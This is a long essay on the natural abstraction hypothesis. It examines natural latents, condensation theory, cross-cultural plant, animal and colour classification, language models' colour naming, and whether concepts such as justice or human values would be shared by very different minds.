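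Whether an animal is a dog is roughly redundant over its features, since a clear view of its face, a bark or a sample of DNA is usually enough to tell. But the concept doesn't mediate between the features, because some of them remain correlated among dogs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all dogs are small, and that 90 per cent of small dogs but only 10 per cent of large ones have a high-pitched bark. Somebody who knows only that an animal is a dog is missing one bit of information about whether it is small, and hearing it bark supplies about half of that bit. The features become independent only when the concept is divided into sizes, breeds and ages.

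The theorem requires only redundancy from the speaker's latent, so the failure of mediation is less damaging than it looks. However, "mammal" and "dog or cat" are also redundant, since a face or a sample of DNA reveals them equally well. The theorem therefore gives some reason to think that a very different mind could understand "dog", but not that it would pick out dogs as a group worth naming.

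### The atoms of a dog

Redundancy also depends on the scale of the observables. If they are single atoms, a single atom doesn't show that it is part of a dog, because a carbon atom in the same state could just as well be part of a cat or an elephant. The information is in how the atoms are arranged. Information theorists call information synergistic when a combination contains it and the parts alone don't. In the simplest case, seeing one of two tossed fair coins gives no clue about whether they match, but seeing both shows whether they do.

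Using larger pieces solves part of the problem, since a single cell with its DNA, or a paw, is enough to identify a dog. But this is partly luck, because nearly every cell happens to contain a copy of the same DNA. In a precisely engineered machine, the position of one arm might be consistent with two different tasks, and you couldn't tell from any small part which one the machine was doing. One suggestion is to use the frames of a film of the whole object as the observables, since each frame shows how the parts are arranged. This works for the dog, but we would no longer be trying to explain how a dog is an abstraction over its own parts.

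Researchers who work on natural latents accept that the objection is serious. They think full redundancy is too strict for most everyday concepts. The weaker requirement, that the latent can still be worked out after any one part is removed, is too lenient, because people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. A natural compromise would be to require that most random samples of, say, 2 per cent of the atoms are enough to work out the latent. But information can be artificially encoded so that any 2 per cent of the parts reveal it and any smaller sample reveals nothing, and these encodings rule out the obvious theorem. Another proposal, which no one has yet made precise, is to build up in levels, with molecules as abstractions over atoms, cells over molecules and so on up to the dog.

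### Is there a level at which "dog" is needed?

The energy of a gas in a sealed box sets a high standard for a natural abstraction. Suppose someone wants to predict the speed of one molecule a long time from now. Their predictions improve as they learn physics, until they know the average energy and the distribution of speeds that follows from it. After that, no slightly more detailed quantity would help. Only an exact simulation of every molecule would improve the prediction, and no real mind could carry that out, so every capable mind ends up at the same level of detail.

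A more capable mind could keep improving its predictions about a particular dog by adding detail. Knowing that an animal is a dog helps to predict whether it will chase a ball. Knowing that it is a retriever helps more, and knowing its age and how its owner trained it helps further. But few animals are halfway between a dog and a cat, so a mind that sorts animals coarsely has little reason to draw the boundary anywhere other than in that gap. The gap is less clean between dogs and wolves, which can interbreed.

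To survive, a mouse has to avoid the local cat every time, and most of the features that cats around the world share are irrelevant to this. The category "fast thing that eats mice" might be more useful to a mouse than "cat", since it includes owls and weasels and leaves out old, well-fed cats. More generally, the world contains an enormous number of latents, most of them useless to any given creature.

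The usual reply is that latents differ in how much of the world they cover. The shared features of cats recur across much of the Earth's surface, while the genome of one cat recurs only in that cat's cells. A mind that doesn't yet know what it will need should therefore prefer the latent with wider coverage, though a mouse that lives near one particular cat has good reason to make an exception. This is a sensible default, but coverage can't fully explain which concepts people have, because soil bacteria cover far more of the world than cats do and hardly anyone has a concept of any particular species of them. A creature's size, senses and needs determine which of the available latents it forms, so two minds could have access to all the same latents and share few of the concepts they use.

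### Condensation

Trees show why a single latent is often not enough. Two firs share things that a fir and an acacia don't, such as needles. If a latent for trees included needles, nobody could work it out from an acacia. If it left them out, one fir would still help to predict another even once the latent was known, so mediation would fail. The set of all trees therefore has no exact natural latent, although it seems obvious that all trees share something and all firs share something more.

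Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, handles this by allowing many latents at once. Each latent has a scope, the set of observables it is about. One latent might have all trees as its scope, another only the firs, and another a single fir with its broken branch. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, explains the aim with an information desk. A clerk answers questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks several questions together, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the pile of fetched notebooks as light as possible. If visitors ask about both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, the pile is lighter when the mathematics that the two share is in one notebook with both tags than when it is repeated. According to *Condensation and relevance*, this differs from ordinary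 compression in that a typical question needs only a small part of the stored information.

In the probabilistic version, let L_S be the latent with scope S, and let A be the set of observables somebody asks about. The cost is

C(A) = Σ H(L_S | all latents with a larger scope that includes S)

where the sum runs over every scope S that overlaps A. The cost can't be lower than H(X_A), the information that the observables in A actually contain. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every possible A.

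*Elementary condensation* works through a small case. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Three ways of storing the words give different costs:

- If each word is stored separately at two bits, a question about the first two words costs four bits. They contain only three, because they share a topic.
- If the topic is stored once, with all three words as its scope, and one further bit is stored for each word, every question costs exactly the information it asks for.
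- If the topic is stored with only the second and third words as its scope, the first word has to carry its own copy, and a question about the first two words costs four bits again.

The lowest cost thus requires both the right concept and the right scope for it.

*A summary of condensation* sets out what this implies about where two minds would agree. Suppose both have perfect condensations of the same observables. For any scope, each mind has a bundle made up of the latent for that scope and all the latents above it (those whose scopes include it). Each mind's bundle is then a function of the other's. For example, they would agree on everything that firs have in common, including what firs share with all other trees, though one might describe firs from scratch and the other as trees with needles. The agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case in which only one latent is shared.

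Condensation is looser than the theory of natural latents because it allows several levels, but its exact form is no less strict about redundancy. According to *A summary of condensation*, a perfect condensation exists only if each observable alone determines every latent whose scope includes it. A three-legged dog therefore causes the same problem as before. Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect cases. The second mind can then use a somewhat larger set of latents to recover the first mind's concept, with an error bounded by how far the latents depart from the ideal structure.

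Some data can't be condensed even approximately, and the two coins are an example. If a lamp lights up when they match, any two of these three observables are independent. Each contains one bit, but all three together contain only two bits, because any two determine the third. Storing the three separately means reading three bits instead of two to answer a question about all of them. Storing both coins in a shared notebook means reading two bits instead of one to answer a question about one coin. Synergistic information is therefore a problem for condensation, as it was for the atoms of a dog.

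In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat considers a picture of a tree. One latent might give the tree's rough position and shape, and others the details of each branch. If the tree is much larger than its branches, somebody could work out its overall shape without looking at any particular branch, and the two kinds of latent stay separate. If the scales are closer together, a large branch is part of the overall shape, and it is unclear which latent should describe it. Where the latents' scopes are well separated, Eisenstat expects the latents in two minds' good condensations to match one to one. Otherwise he expects only that a few of one mind's latents will determine each latent of the other. He also says there are reasons to think that the colours at different points of a visual scene often won't have this kind of condensation. His main worked example of such a condensation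 uses sums of dice rolls, and he would like less artificial examples.

The theory assumes that the two minds start from the same observables, but the review in *Condensation* points out that dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on it. The review adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed and depends on the rather artificial rule for fetching notebooks. There is little experimental support so far. *Elementary condensation* used the cost to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, but didn't test whether two low-cost sets of latents agree, which is the claim that matters for natural abstractions.

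### How different peoples classify plants and animals

If living kinds are natural abstractions, people who have had little contact with one another should divide them up in much the same way. In *Animal Species and Evolution* (1963), the biologist Ernst Mayr reported that people he had lived with in the mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished. They used the same name for two species of inconspicuous warbler.

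Plant names match scientific species less closely. *Principles of Tzeltal Plant Classification* (Berlin, Breedlove and Raven, 1974) describes how Tzeltal Maya farmers in southern Mexico name plants. Of roughly 470 basic categories, about 60 per cent corresponded to a single species. Most of the others covered several species, and a few covered only part of one, usually a cultivated species. Berlin concluded that people everywhere recognise the same basic level of classification, the level of oak or trout, because the differences between kinds at that level are too obvious to miss.

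Shared human eyesight could explain some of this agreement, but it can't explain why the kinds people distinguish by eye also tend to breed separately and differ in their DNA. This is the best evidence that kinds of living thing are natural abstractions, because people form these categories without using facts about breeding or DNA.

Cultures agree less about categories above the basic level. Ralph Bulmer's *Why Is the Cassowary Not a Bird?* (1967) describes a people of the New Guinea highlands who group bats with flying birds but leave out the cassowary, a large bird that can't fly. Practical needs also affect which distinctions people make. Eugene Hunn's *The Utilitarian Factor in Folk Biological Classification* (1982) argues that Berlin underestimated these needs. Hunn found that Tzeltal speakers distinguish many kinds of caterpillar, some of which they eat and some of which damage crops,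 but pay little attention to the differences between adult butterflies. The caterpillars and butterflies belong to the same set of species, so the same genetic differences separate them at both stages, and people took up the distinctions they needed.

*The Tree of Life* (López, Atran and colleagues, 1997) compared Itza' Maya in Guatemala with students at the University of Michigan. Both groups sorted local mammals in ways that matched the scientific classification fairly well, but they reasoned from their categories differently. The students thought that a disease found in two very different mammals was more likely to affect all mammals than one found in two similar ones. The Itza' relied more on what they knew about how particular animals live and how a disease might spread.

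Coley, Medin and Atran (1997), in *Does Rank Have Its Privilege?*, asked the same two populations how far they would extend a new fact about a plant or animal. Both were confident in extending it to all oaks or all trout, but much less confident in extending it to all trees or all fish. The students' answers are surprising because Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, had found that American students treat "tree" and "fish" as the basic categories when they name things and list their features. City dwellers seem to expect "oak" to be a more informative category than "tree" even when they can't tell an oak from an elm.

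How easily people learn a word is therefore a poor guide to how natural the concept is. English-speaking children usually learn "tree" long before "oak", although descent, DNA and the way people in both places reason all give stronger support for "oak" as a natural concept.

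## Colour words

Parents teach "red" the way they teach "tree", by pointing at a few examples and saying the word. A creature with quite different senses could arrive at "tree" by comparing the shapes of plants. It is much less clear that the creature would arrive at "red", because that category depends partly on cells in the human eye.

The light from a surface is a mixture of wavelengths, and its spectrum is the amount of light at each one. People see colour with three types of cell, called cones, which are most sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths. A cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs, whatever wavelengths that light had. The eye therefore reduces a spectrum to three numbers, and two lights that produce the same three numbers look identical. For example, a lemon reflects a broad band of wavelengths and a phone displays its picture with a mixture of red,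 green and a little blue light, but the two can match exactly. If we describe a spectrum by its strength at 31 wavelengths, the three cone responses put three constraints on those 31 numbers. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the light without changing how it looks. Many birds have four types of cone and could tell some of these lights apart.

### The World Color Survey

In 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed that every language draws its basic colour words from the same eleven categories. They had studied twenty languages, most of them written languages of industrial societies, and had interviewed speakers around San Francisco who all knew English. Critics thought this choice of languages and speakers might explain the agreement they found across languages.

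The World Color Survey, which began in 1976, was a much larger test. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes how fieldworkers visited speakers of 110 unwritten languages from 45 language families, with an average of 24 speakers per language. They showed each speaker 330 coloured chips, one at a time, and asked what colour each was called. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black to white. Speakers also pointed out the best examples of each colour word.

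Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, tested whether colour words from different languages agreed more than chance would produce. They gave each word a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colours in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. They then added up the distances from each word to the nearest word in every other language. They also created 1,000 imaginary surveys by randomly rotating each language's words around the circle of hues, which kept the arrangement of words within each language but destroyed any agreement between languages. The words were closer together in the real survey than in any of the imaginary ones, and they tended to cluster near the colours that English speakers call red, yellow, green, blue and so on.

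The boundaries vary more. Most of the languages have one word for green and blue, and almost all lack separate words for pink and orange. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* gives the example of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, in which one word covers most of English green and blue and another covers parts of green, yellow and orange. Kay and Regier recount experiments in which Berinmo speakers were better at telling remembered colours apart when a Berinmo boundary separated them, but not when an English boundary did. English speakers showed the reverse. According to Kay and Cook, later analysis found that Berinmo does fit the general pattern, though a few other languages don't.

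Speakers of the same language also name colours differently. *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity* (Lindsey and Brown, 2009) found that 2,367 of the survey's speakers fell into three to six recurring patterns of naming, and that speakers of the same language often followed different ones. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, agree even less. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hadza speakers often gave no name to a coloured tile and agreed little about most tiles. Colour words may seem easy to share partly because English speakers get much practice with them.

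The survey is good evidence that people's colour categories aren't arbitrary. It can't show whether people agree because of how the world is or because of how their eyes work, since nearly everyone in it would have had the same three types of cone.

### A small vocabulary and accurate communication

One explanation is that languages divide colours efficiently. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, count a set of categories as good if it groups colours that look alike and separates colours that look different. The space of colours that people can perceive has an irregular shape, which makes some divisions better than others, and they argue that real languages come close to the best divisions. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* objects that Regier and his colleagues considered only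 systems of up to six categories, and that their criterion gives unsatisfactory results for eleven, the number in most industrialised societies.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, use a more general measure. A speaker has a colour in mind, M, which is slightly blurred because people can't distinguish very similar shades. The speaker says a word, W, and the listener tries to work out the actual colour, U. An efficient vocabulary minimises

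F = I(M; W) − β · I(W; U)

I(M; W) is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits a word preserves about what the speaker had in mind. I(W; U) is its accuracy, the number of bits a word gives the listener about the colour. β sets how much weight accuracy gets relative to complexity.

A language with a single colour word has zero complexity and zero accuracy. Two words that speakers use equally often, with no overlap, have a complexity of one bit. A separate word for each of the 330 chips would have a complexity of about 8.4 bits if all the chips came up equally often. A word can't contain more information about the colour than about the speaker's idea of it, so each bit of accuracy requires at least one bit of complexity. If β is 1 or less, no vocabulary does better than a single word. As β rises above 1, the best vocabulary gains categories.

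The real languages fit best with β at about 1.03, and on average they miss the theoretical optimum by only 0.18 bits. To check whether similar category systems would do just as well, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by rotating its categories around the hues. Of the real languages, 93 per cent were more efficient than all their variants.

The theory does not fit the data perfectly. It predicts that yellow should be among the first categories to appear, but the simplest vocabularies in the survey have words for black, white and red and no dominant word for yellow. The fit also depends on how often people need to refer to each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from the naming data, though they tested the result on languages they had left out. When they assumed instead that people refer to all the chips equally often, the average loss rose to 0.24 bits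 and the predicted categories matched the real ones considerably less well.

These results are also relevant to Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions come in discrete steps. In the theory, a new category appears at a definite value of β, but it starts out weak and strengthens gradually. Languages can differ in how strong a category is, as well as in whether they have it. For example, Agarabi (Papua New Guinea) and Dyimini (Ivory Coast) have similar systems with six main categories, but Dyimini has a clear category for blue, while Agarabi speakers agree much less on the corresponding category.

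The most important assumption for natural abstractions is Zaslavsky and colleagues' use of CIELAB, a colour space that describes human vision. The principle of efficiency might hold for any mind, but the categories it yields depend on which colours look alike to that mind. Kay and Cook describe a simulation in which artificial agents developed colour words by interacting. When the agents were as limited as people in telling similar hues apart, their words matched the survey well.

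### Colour naming by language models

Language models have no cones, so they seem at first to offer an independent test. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to name the 330 chips in English, presenting each colour as three numbers or, for models that accept images, as a coloured square. Many did badly despite all the English in their training data. Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 came close to matching English speakers' naming.

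A second experiment tested four of the larger models without English colour words. Imel and Zaslavsky assigned invented words to the colours at random and gave a model a sample of the pairs, describing the numbers only as "features". The model then labelled all 330 colours, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reported an earlier experiment of this kind with people, in which the invented vocabularies came to resemble those in the survey. The models' vocabularies likewise became more like human ones, and they also became more efficient. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range from simple to complex vocabularies, and the other three settled on simple ones.

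This is weaker evidence for convergence than it looks. The three numbers were sRGB values, the amounts of red, green and blue that a screen mixes to produce a colour. Engineers designed sRGB around human cones, so it leaves out differences in spectrum that people can't see. The models therefore couldn't have put two lights that look the same to people in different categories. All the models performed worse when Imel and Zaslavsky gave the colours as CIELAB coordinates, which suggests that the models' familiarity with how people write colours down also matters.

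Two papers also show differences between models and people. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared versions of one model that processed images identically but had language components of different sizes. "Brown" made up 10 per cent of the smallest version's answers and 3 per cent of those from a version eight times as large. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions that people keep.

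### Convex regions and the space they are in

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors defines natural concepts geometrically. He represents things as points in a conceptual space. The dimensions of the space are qualities such as hue and brightness, and the distance between two points represents how different the things seem. He defines a natural property as a convex region of such a space, meaning that if two colours belong to it, so does every colour between them. According to Kay and Cook, the categories in the World Color Survey tend to be convex.

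Convexity helps explain fast learning. Someone can divide a space by remembering one typical example for each word and giving each new case the word whose example is nearest. On a scale from 0 for black to 10 for white, typical examples at 1, 5 and 9 put the boundaries at 3 and 7. A learner who hears "grey" applied to shades 4 and 6 can average them to get the typical grey, and then classify shades they have never seen. The distances in the space act as a shared prior, like the one that let the bartender understand a gesture.

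Gärdenfors also argues that convexity helps people mean the same thing by a word. He cites a game in which one player sees a colour and sends one of a few words, and the other guesses the colour. The closer the guess, the more both players score. If the colour space is convex and has definite edges, and similarity varies smoothly across it, the game has a stable outcome in which the words divide the space into convex regions around typical examples. The game can have several such outcomes, though, so two communities could settle on different words.

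A further argument applies even if the two people have different spaces. Suppose that when a speaker has shade x in mind, the listener pictures shade f(x), where both shades are on a scale from 0 to 1 and f is continuous. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, f(x) − x must be zero somewhere, and at that shade they agree. The argument guarantees agreement on only one shade. If f(x) = 1 − x, for example, the listener pictures white whenever the speaker means black, and they agree only on the middle grey. People rule out cases like this by correcting one another.

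Whether a region is convex depends on the space. On the circle of hues that people perceive, violet, purple and red are neighbours, so a word for all three would cover one unbroken stretch. If we arrange pure lights by wavelength instead, violet and red are at opposite ends with green between them, and the same word would cover two separate pieces. A bird with four types of cone might have a convex category that includes only one of two lights that look identical to people. This is no objection to Gärdenfors's theory, which is about what makes concepts economical for human beings. But a concept that is natural in his sense may not be one that a wide range of minds would form.

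### What people born blind know about colour

About 8 per cent of men and 0.6 per cent of women of European descent have red-green colour blindness, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. They confuse some reds with browns and some pinks with greys, but they can still name colours. This suggests that colour concepts don't depend entirely on having a particular perceptual space.

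People blind from birth provide a stronger test. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about why things have the colours they do. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites evidence that blind children and adults use colour words appropriately in context.

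Blind people's knowledge of colour differs from sighted people's in ways that suggest how they learned it. In a study described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, all but a few blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but the group did not use colour to sort them. Blind and sighted people also differed noticeably when they grouped animals by colour. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, the two groups agree more about bananas and stop signs than about manufactured things whose colour has no function. This makes sense if blind people infer colours partly from explanations, since there is a reason for stop signs to be red but usually no reason for a mug to be a particular colour.

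Language alone can convey how colours relate to one another and to familiar things, but it can't let a blind person tell whether an unfamiliar shirt is red without help from another person or a device. A blind person and a sighted person can discuss traffic lights for years without misunderstanding each other, although only the sighted person can apply the word "red" to a new surface by looking. Their mutual understanding shows that they share the part of the concept that the conversation uses.

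### Surfaces, light and human judgements

Whether colour words name natural latents depends on whether the observables are surfaces or people's judgements. Suppose first that they are patches of an evenly painted wall, and someone measures the spectrum each patch reflects under several known lamps. The obvious latent is the paint's reflectance, the share of light it reflects at each wavelength. Any one patch is enough to work out the reflectance, so redundancy holds. Once the reflectance is known, measuring one patch adds almost no information about another, so mediation holds approximately. If the observables are instead white cards around a lamp-lit room, the lamp's spectrum is a natural latent for the same reasons. A mind with suitable instruments could find both latents without knowing anything about people.

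"Red" satisfies only redundancy over the patches. If there are sixteen equally common red paints, someone who knows only that the wall is red lacks four bits about which paint it is, and can learn all four from a single patch. Naming the exact shade isn't enough either, because two paints can match in daylight and differ under a lamp. Someone who knows only the daylight shade could still learn how one patch looks under the lamp by examining another.

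By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, a mind that tracks reflectance has enough information to work out whether the wall is red. But it would need to know about human eyes and words to find the right rule, and it has little reason to look for one. Surfaces come in every shade between red and orange, so there is no gap between the two like the one between dogs and cats. Colour also predicts an object's other properties poorly. *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck* (2022) found that the average colour of an object in a photograph gives little information about what kind of object it is, even among kinds chosen because colour might identify them.

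Suppose that the observables are people's judgements of one chip, that the latent is how English speakers in general name it, and that the chip is equally likely to be one that three quarters of them call blue or one that only a quarter do. As with the loaded die, both conditions hold over large groups. One person's answer reduces the uncertainty about the latent from 1 bit to 0.81, but the answers of 100 people chosen at random reduce it to almost zero. "What English speakers call blue" is therefore a good natural latent over large groups of English speakers. Human behaviour is part of the environment, so a mind that needed to predict their speech would have reason to form this latent.

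The result changes again if each group speaks a different language. Questioning people who have one word for both green and blue wouldn't reveal where English speakers divide them, so the English boundary isn't redundant across languages. The clusters that Kay and Regier found are a better candidate for a natural abstraction. In condensation, they could belong to a latent whose scope is all the languages, with a further latent for each language's own boundaries.

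## Justice, games and other words for human practices

English speakers partly determine where "blue" ends, and many other words depend on people even more. When Wentworth published a plan in 2021 for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, a reader objected that it might work for "tree" but not for "justice". The reader argued that we can recover a concept from the world only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, not on the history or biology of whoever holds it. People's ideas of justice seem to owe a lot to inborn social instincts. These instincts take a lot of information to specify, and evolution produced them through a long series of accidents that another species wouldn't have shared.

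The reader allowed that game theory might supply some natural abstractions related to justice. Suppose two traders each gain 3 coins from an honest exchange, and a trader who cheats gains 5 but never deals with that partner again. If the chance of another exchange is always p, honest traders earn 3/(1 − p) coins each on average, which is more than 5 whenever p is above 0.4. The calculation isn't specific to humans, so any creatures that deal with one another repeatedly have a reason to keep track of who cheats.

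Game theory gives less guidance on how to share things out. Suppose two heirs each demand part of an estate, and legal costs will consume all of it if their demands add up to more than the whole. If one heir will demand 70 per cent, the other can do no better than demand 30, and vice versa, so this division is stable, as is every other. An equal split stands out, though people also divide things by need, work, age or rank. Instinct and history must therefore determine which custom a society follows. The possible customs form a continuum, so two societies' ideas of a fair share could differ by one per cent. This part of justice doesn't fit Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions come in discrete steps.

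### Games without a common feature

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein used the word "game" to argue that the things a word covers need not all share a single feature. Chess has a winner, but a child who throws a ball against a wall isn't trying to beat anyone. Some games need skill and others only luck. Wittgenstein saw a network of overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family. Even so, people teach the word by giving a few examples.

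A concept can lack a common feature and still be a natural latent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are fifteen features, such as having rules or a winner, and that each is present in 80 per cent of games and 20 per cent of other activities. No feature belongs to every game, and fewer than 4 per cent of games have all fifteen. Suppose also that the features are independent once we know whether an activity is a game, so mediation holds exactly. If games and other activities are equally common, someone who checks one feature will classify an activity correctly 80 per cent of the time. Checking five and going with the majority raises this to 94 per cent, and checking fifteen raises it to 99.6 per cent. The concept is therefore approximately redundant over large groups of features, just as the loading of a die is over large batches of rolls.

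Wentworth made a similar point in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He said that a word can refer to a cluster with a definite average and definite ways of varying, even if nobody can say exactly where the cluster ends. A whale, for example, is on the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs to the mammal cluster.

Real games are less tidy than the fifteen features suggest. Board games resemble one another in ways that ball games don't, so, as with dogs, mediation fails until we divide the concept into kinds. The cluster can also be wider or narrower. The German word *Spiel*, which Wittgenstein used, covers play as well as games. A more serious difficulty is that many of the features are about people. A creature would already need a fairly good model of what people want and have agreed to before it could observe whether an activity has a winner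 or whether the players do it for fun.

### Words that seem to need a human brain

In the 2024 debate over Wentworth and Lorell's model of semantics, a critic listed words whose meanings seemed to depend on human minds. The critic suspected that the latents behind such words can only be described as whatever a human brain's learning process produces. Wentworth accepted some of the examples and resisted others.

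| Words | What they require, according to the critic | Wentworth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "edge", "dappled" | The human visual system | Researchers found such features in image-recognition networks around 2016, so they are specific to vision but not to human brains |
| "behind" | Someone looking at a scene from one position | It may require a certain kind of sense data, but probably not a human way of learning |
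| "salient" | Attention that works like a spotlight | It does, but we can probably describe such attention without describing most of the brain |
| "contaminate", "too much" | Someone with preferences, or norms about what is proper | Mostly accepted |
| "and", "but" | A listener who takes in a sentence word by word | Accepted, but the meaning of whole sentences matters more |
| "butterfingers" | An ability to follow colourful comparisons | Mostly accepted, since analogy seems central to how people learn |

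Wentworth called the list one of the most useful objections he had received in four years of work on the subject. It also contains counterexamples to the inference that a concept is a natural abstraction because people communicate it easily. One is the word "but". "She is rich and honest" and "she is rich but honest" report the same two facts, but the second also suggests that the speaker expects rich people to be dishonest. English speakers notice the difference at once, although few could define it. "But" is therefore as easy to share as most nouns, yet Wentworth agrees that its meaning is specific to the structure of human language.

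Defenders of the hypothesis point out that it is about concepts rather than words, and that one word can refer to different natural abstractions in different contexts. This is fair, but it makes people's easy use of a word less informative, because somebody first has to establish which concept the word refers to. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth suggested that if people who use a word keep confusing one another, that is a sign the word has no natural abstraction behind it. The word "but" causes no such confusion, so this test would miss it.

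### People as part of the environment

The reader who raised the objection about justice also gave the strongest reply to it. People are part of the world, so if influential agents use a concept, it becomes useful for predicting events far away, even if it was unnatural to begin with. Wentworth agreed, and added that the same thing happens without agents, since a tree's DNA helps to predict distant things only where there are many related trees.

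We can test the reply by taking the verdicts of a town's juries as the observables and dividing them at random into two large batches. What the townspeople consider a fair penalty for each common crime is then approximately a natural latent, even if it arose by accident, for the same reasons as "what English speakers call blue". Across towns with different customs, only what all the towns share is redundant, which might include punishing murder more severely than theft.

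An outside observer with no sense of justice could recover the concept in this way. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, if the observer predicts the verdicts as well as the townspeople do, any latent it has that mediates between the batches determines the town's idea of a fair penalty. But the observer would first need to watch a lot of human behaviour. Wentworth conceded in the 2024 debate that a mind trying to understand value-laden human words would probably have to model much of the human learning process. A mind that formed on a planet without people would have no verdicts to explain, and so no reason to form the concept of justice, though it would still have a use for the concept of a gas's energy.

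The reply also applies to almost any stable custom. For example, the side of the road on which a country's people drive is a natural latent over their journeys. If all such customs count as natural, then knowing that justice is natural does little to help us predict whether a mind elsewhere would think in terms of justice.

### Representing a concept and relying on it

Honeybees dance to tell one another where to fly, and biologists can read the direction of food from the dance. Biologists represent the bees' code when they study bees, but they don't use it to find their own way home. An observer of humans could understand justice in the same way and have no use for the concept except in studying humans.

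A mind can also contain all the information in a concept without having a separate representation of it. In an example Wentworth gave in 2020, a simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, including what they did because of their values. Somebody who wanted to point to those values would still need a rule for finding them among the molecules.

The theorem is about what information a mind's model contains, so it shows at most that the mind could represent the concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis claims more. If minds converge on the same abstractions because limited memory forces them to predict from summaries, then they must rely on those abstractions as well as be able to represent them. Not every mind has to use every natural abstraction, though, as the example of snow showed.

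Which concepts a mind relies on depends partly on what it wants. The reader who raised the objection about justice compared this to compressing a file. The best way to compress a file without losing information doesn't depend on anybody's aims, but if some information must be discarded, the best choice of what to discard depends on them. If a moneylender and a stray dog could each remember only one fact about every person they met, the moneylender would remember who repays debts and the dog would remember who gives it food. Both facts may be equally easy to learn from the person's behaviour.

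### The things people care about and their values

Wentworth also distinguishes the things people care about from their values. He said on the AXRP podcast that he cares about trousers, windows and trees, and not much about fluctuations in quantum fields. If people mostly care about such high-level things, a good theory of abstraction would greatly narrow down what their values could be about, but it wouldn't show how they weigh one thing against another. For example, two people may disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety, though they need to share the concept of liberty to have that disagreement.

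In 2020 Wentworth gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to make predictions would end up with a simple representation of human values. He accepted that values are a jumble of rules of thumb produced by evolution, but argued that trees are a biological jumble too and "tree" still seems to be a natural abstraction. In late 2021 he recalled the 70 per cent as the chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85 per cent. His original estimate had been about values themselves. He said he was more uncertain whether those are a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between distant cultures, and he gave no number.

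In the 2020 discussion, Wentworth also suggested a first check on whether a concept is a natural abstraction, which was whether people can usually work out what he means from a few examples, without a formal definition. He thought human values obviously passed, but evolutionary fitness was less clear because people usually get it wrong without the definition. By late 2021 he had more doubts about whether human values are a natural abstraction, although people found them no harder to talk about than before. His later view suggests that the check deserves little weight for this kind of concept.

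Another participant pointed out that people can easily understand a description that nothing fits. Many people want a voting system that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, and they feel they know what such a system would be. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet all the conditions on one such list.

### Concepts that are easy because people pass them on

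People may have the concepts they do because those concepts are easy to pass on. The argument so far has assumed the reverse, that a concept comes first and people then find it easy or hard to communicate. In the 2024 debate, one participant suggested that ease of communication may be why people think of the world from a third-person point of view. Somebody who only ever needs to find their own way home can remember "left, left, right". To direct a person who starts from somewhere else, they need something like "north of the well". People grow up depending on others who see things from different positions, so they have a strong incentive to think in terms that others can use. An isolated reasoner wouldn't have this incentive. Wentworth replied that he hadn't considered the point before, but thought that such a reasoner might not use many private concepts either.

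This kind of selection can happen without anyone planning it. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes language as a cycle of learning and use, in which forms that are easy to learn, easy to produce or useful tend to replace others.

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, reproduced this cycle with 80 university students. They made 27 pictures by combining three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement, and gave each a random label of two to four syllables. The first student learned the labels of 14 pictures as words in an alien language and then typed a label for all 27. The next student learned from those answers, including the mistakes, and so on through ten students. None of the students knew they were in a chain, and they were only trying to reproduce what they had seen.

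In the first experiment, four such chains each began with 27 different words and ended with two, four, five and four. On Kirby and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the error between one student's words and the next student's fell by an average of 0.75 from the first generation to the last. Some of the later students labelled every picture exactly as their predecessor had, even the pictures they hadn't seen in training. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that moved in a spiral, while the words for bouncing objects depended on their shape. One student remarked that "color is not important to these aliens."

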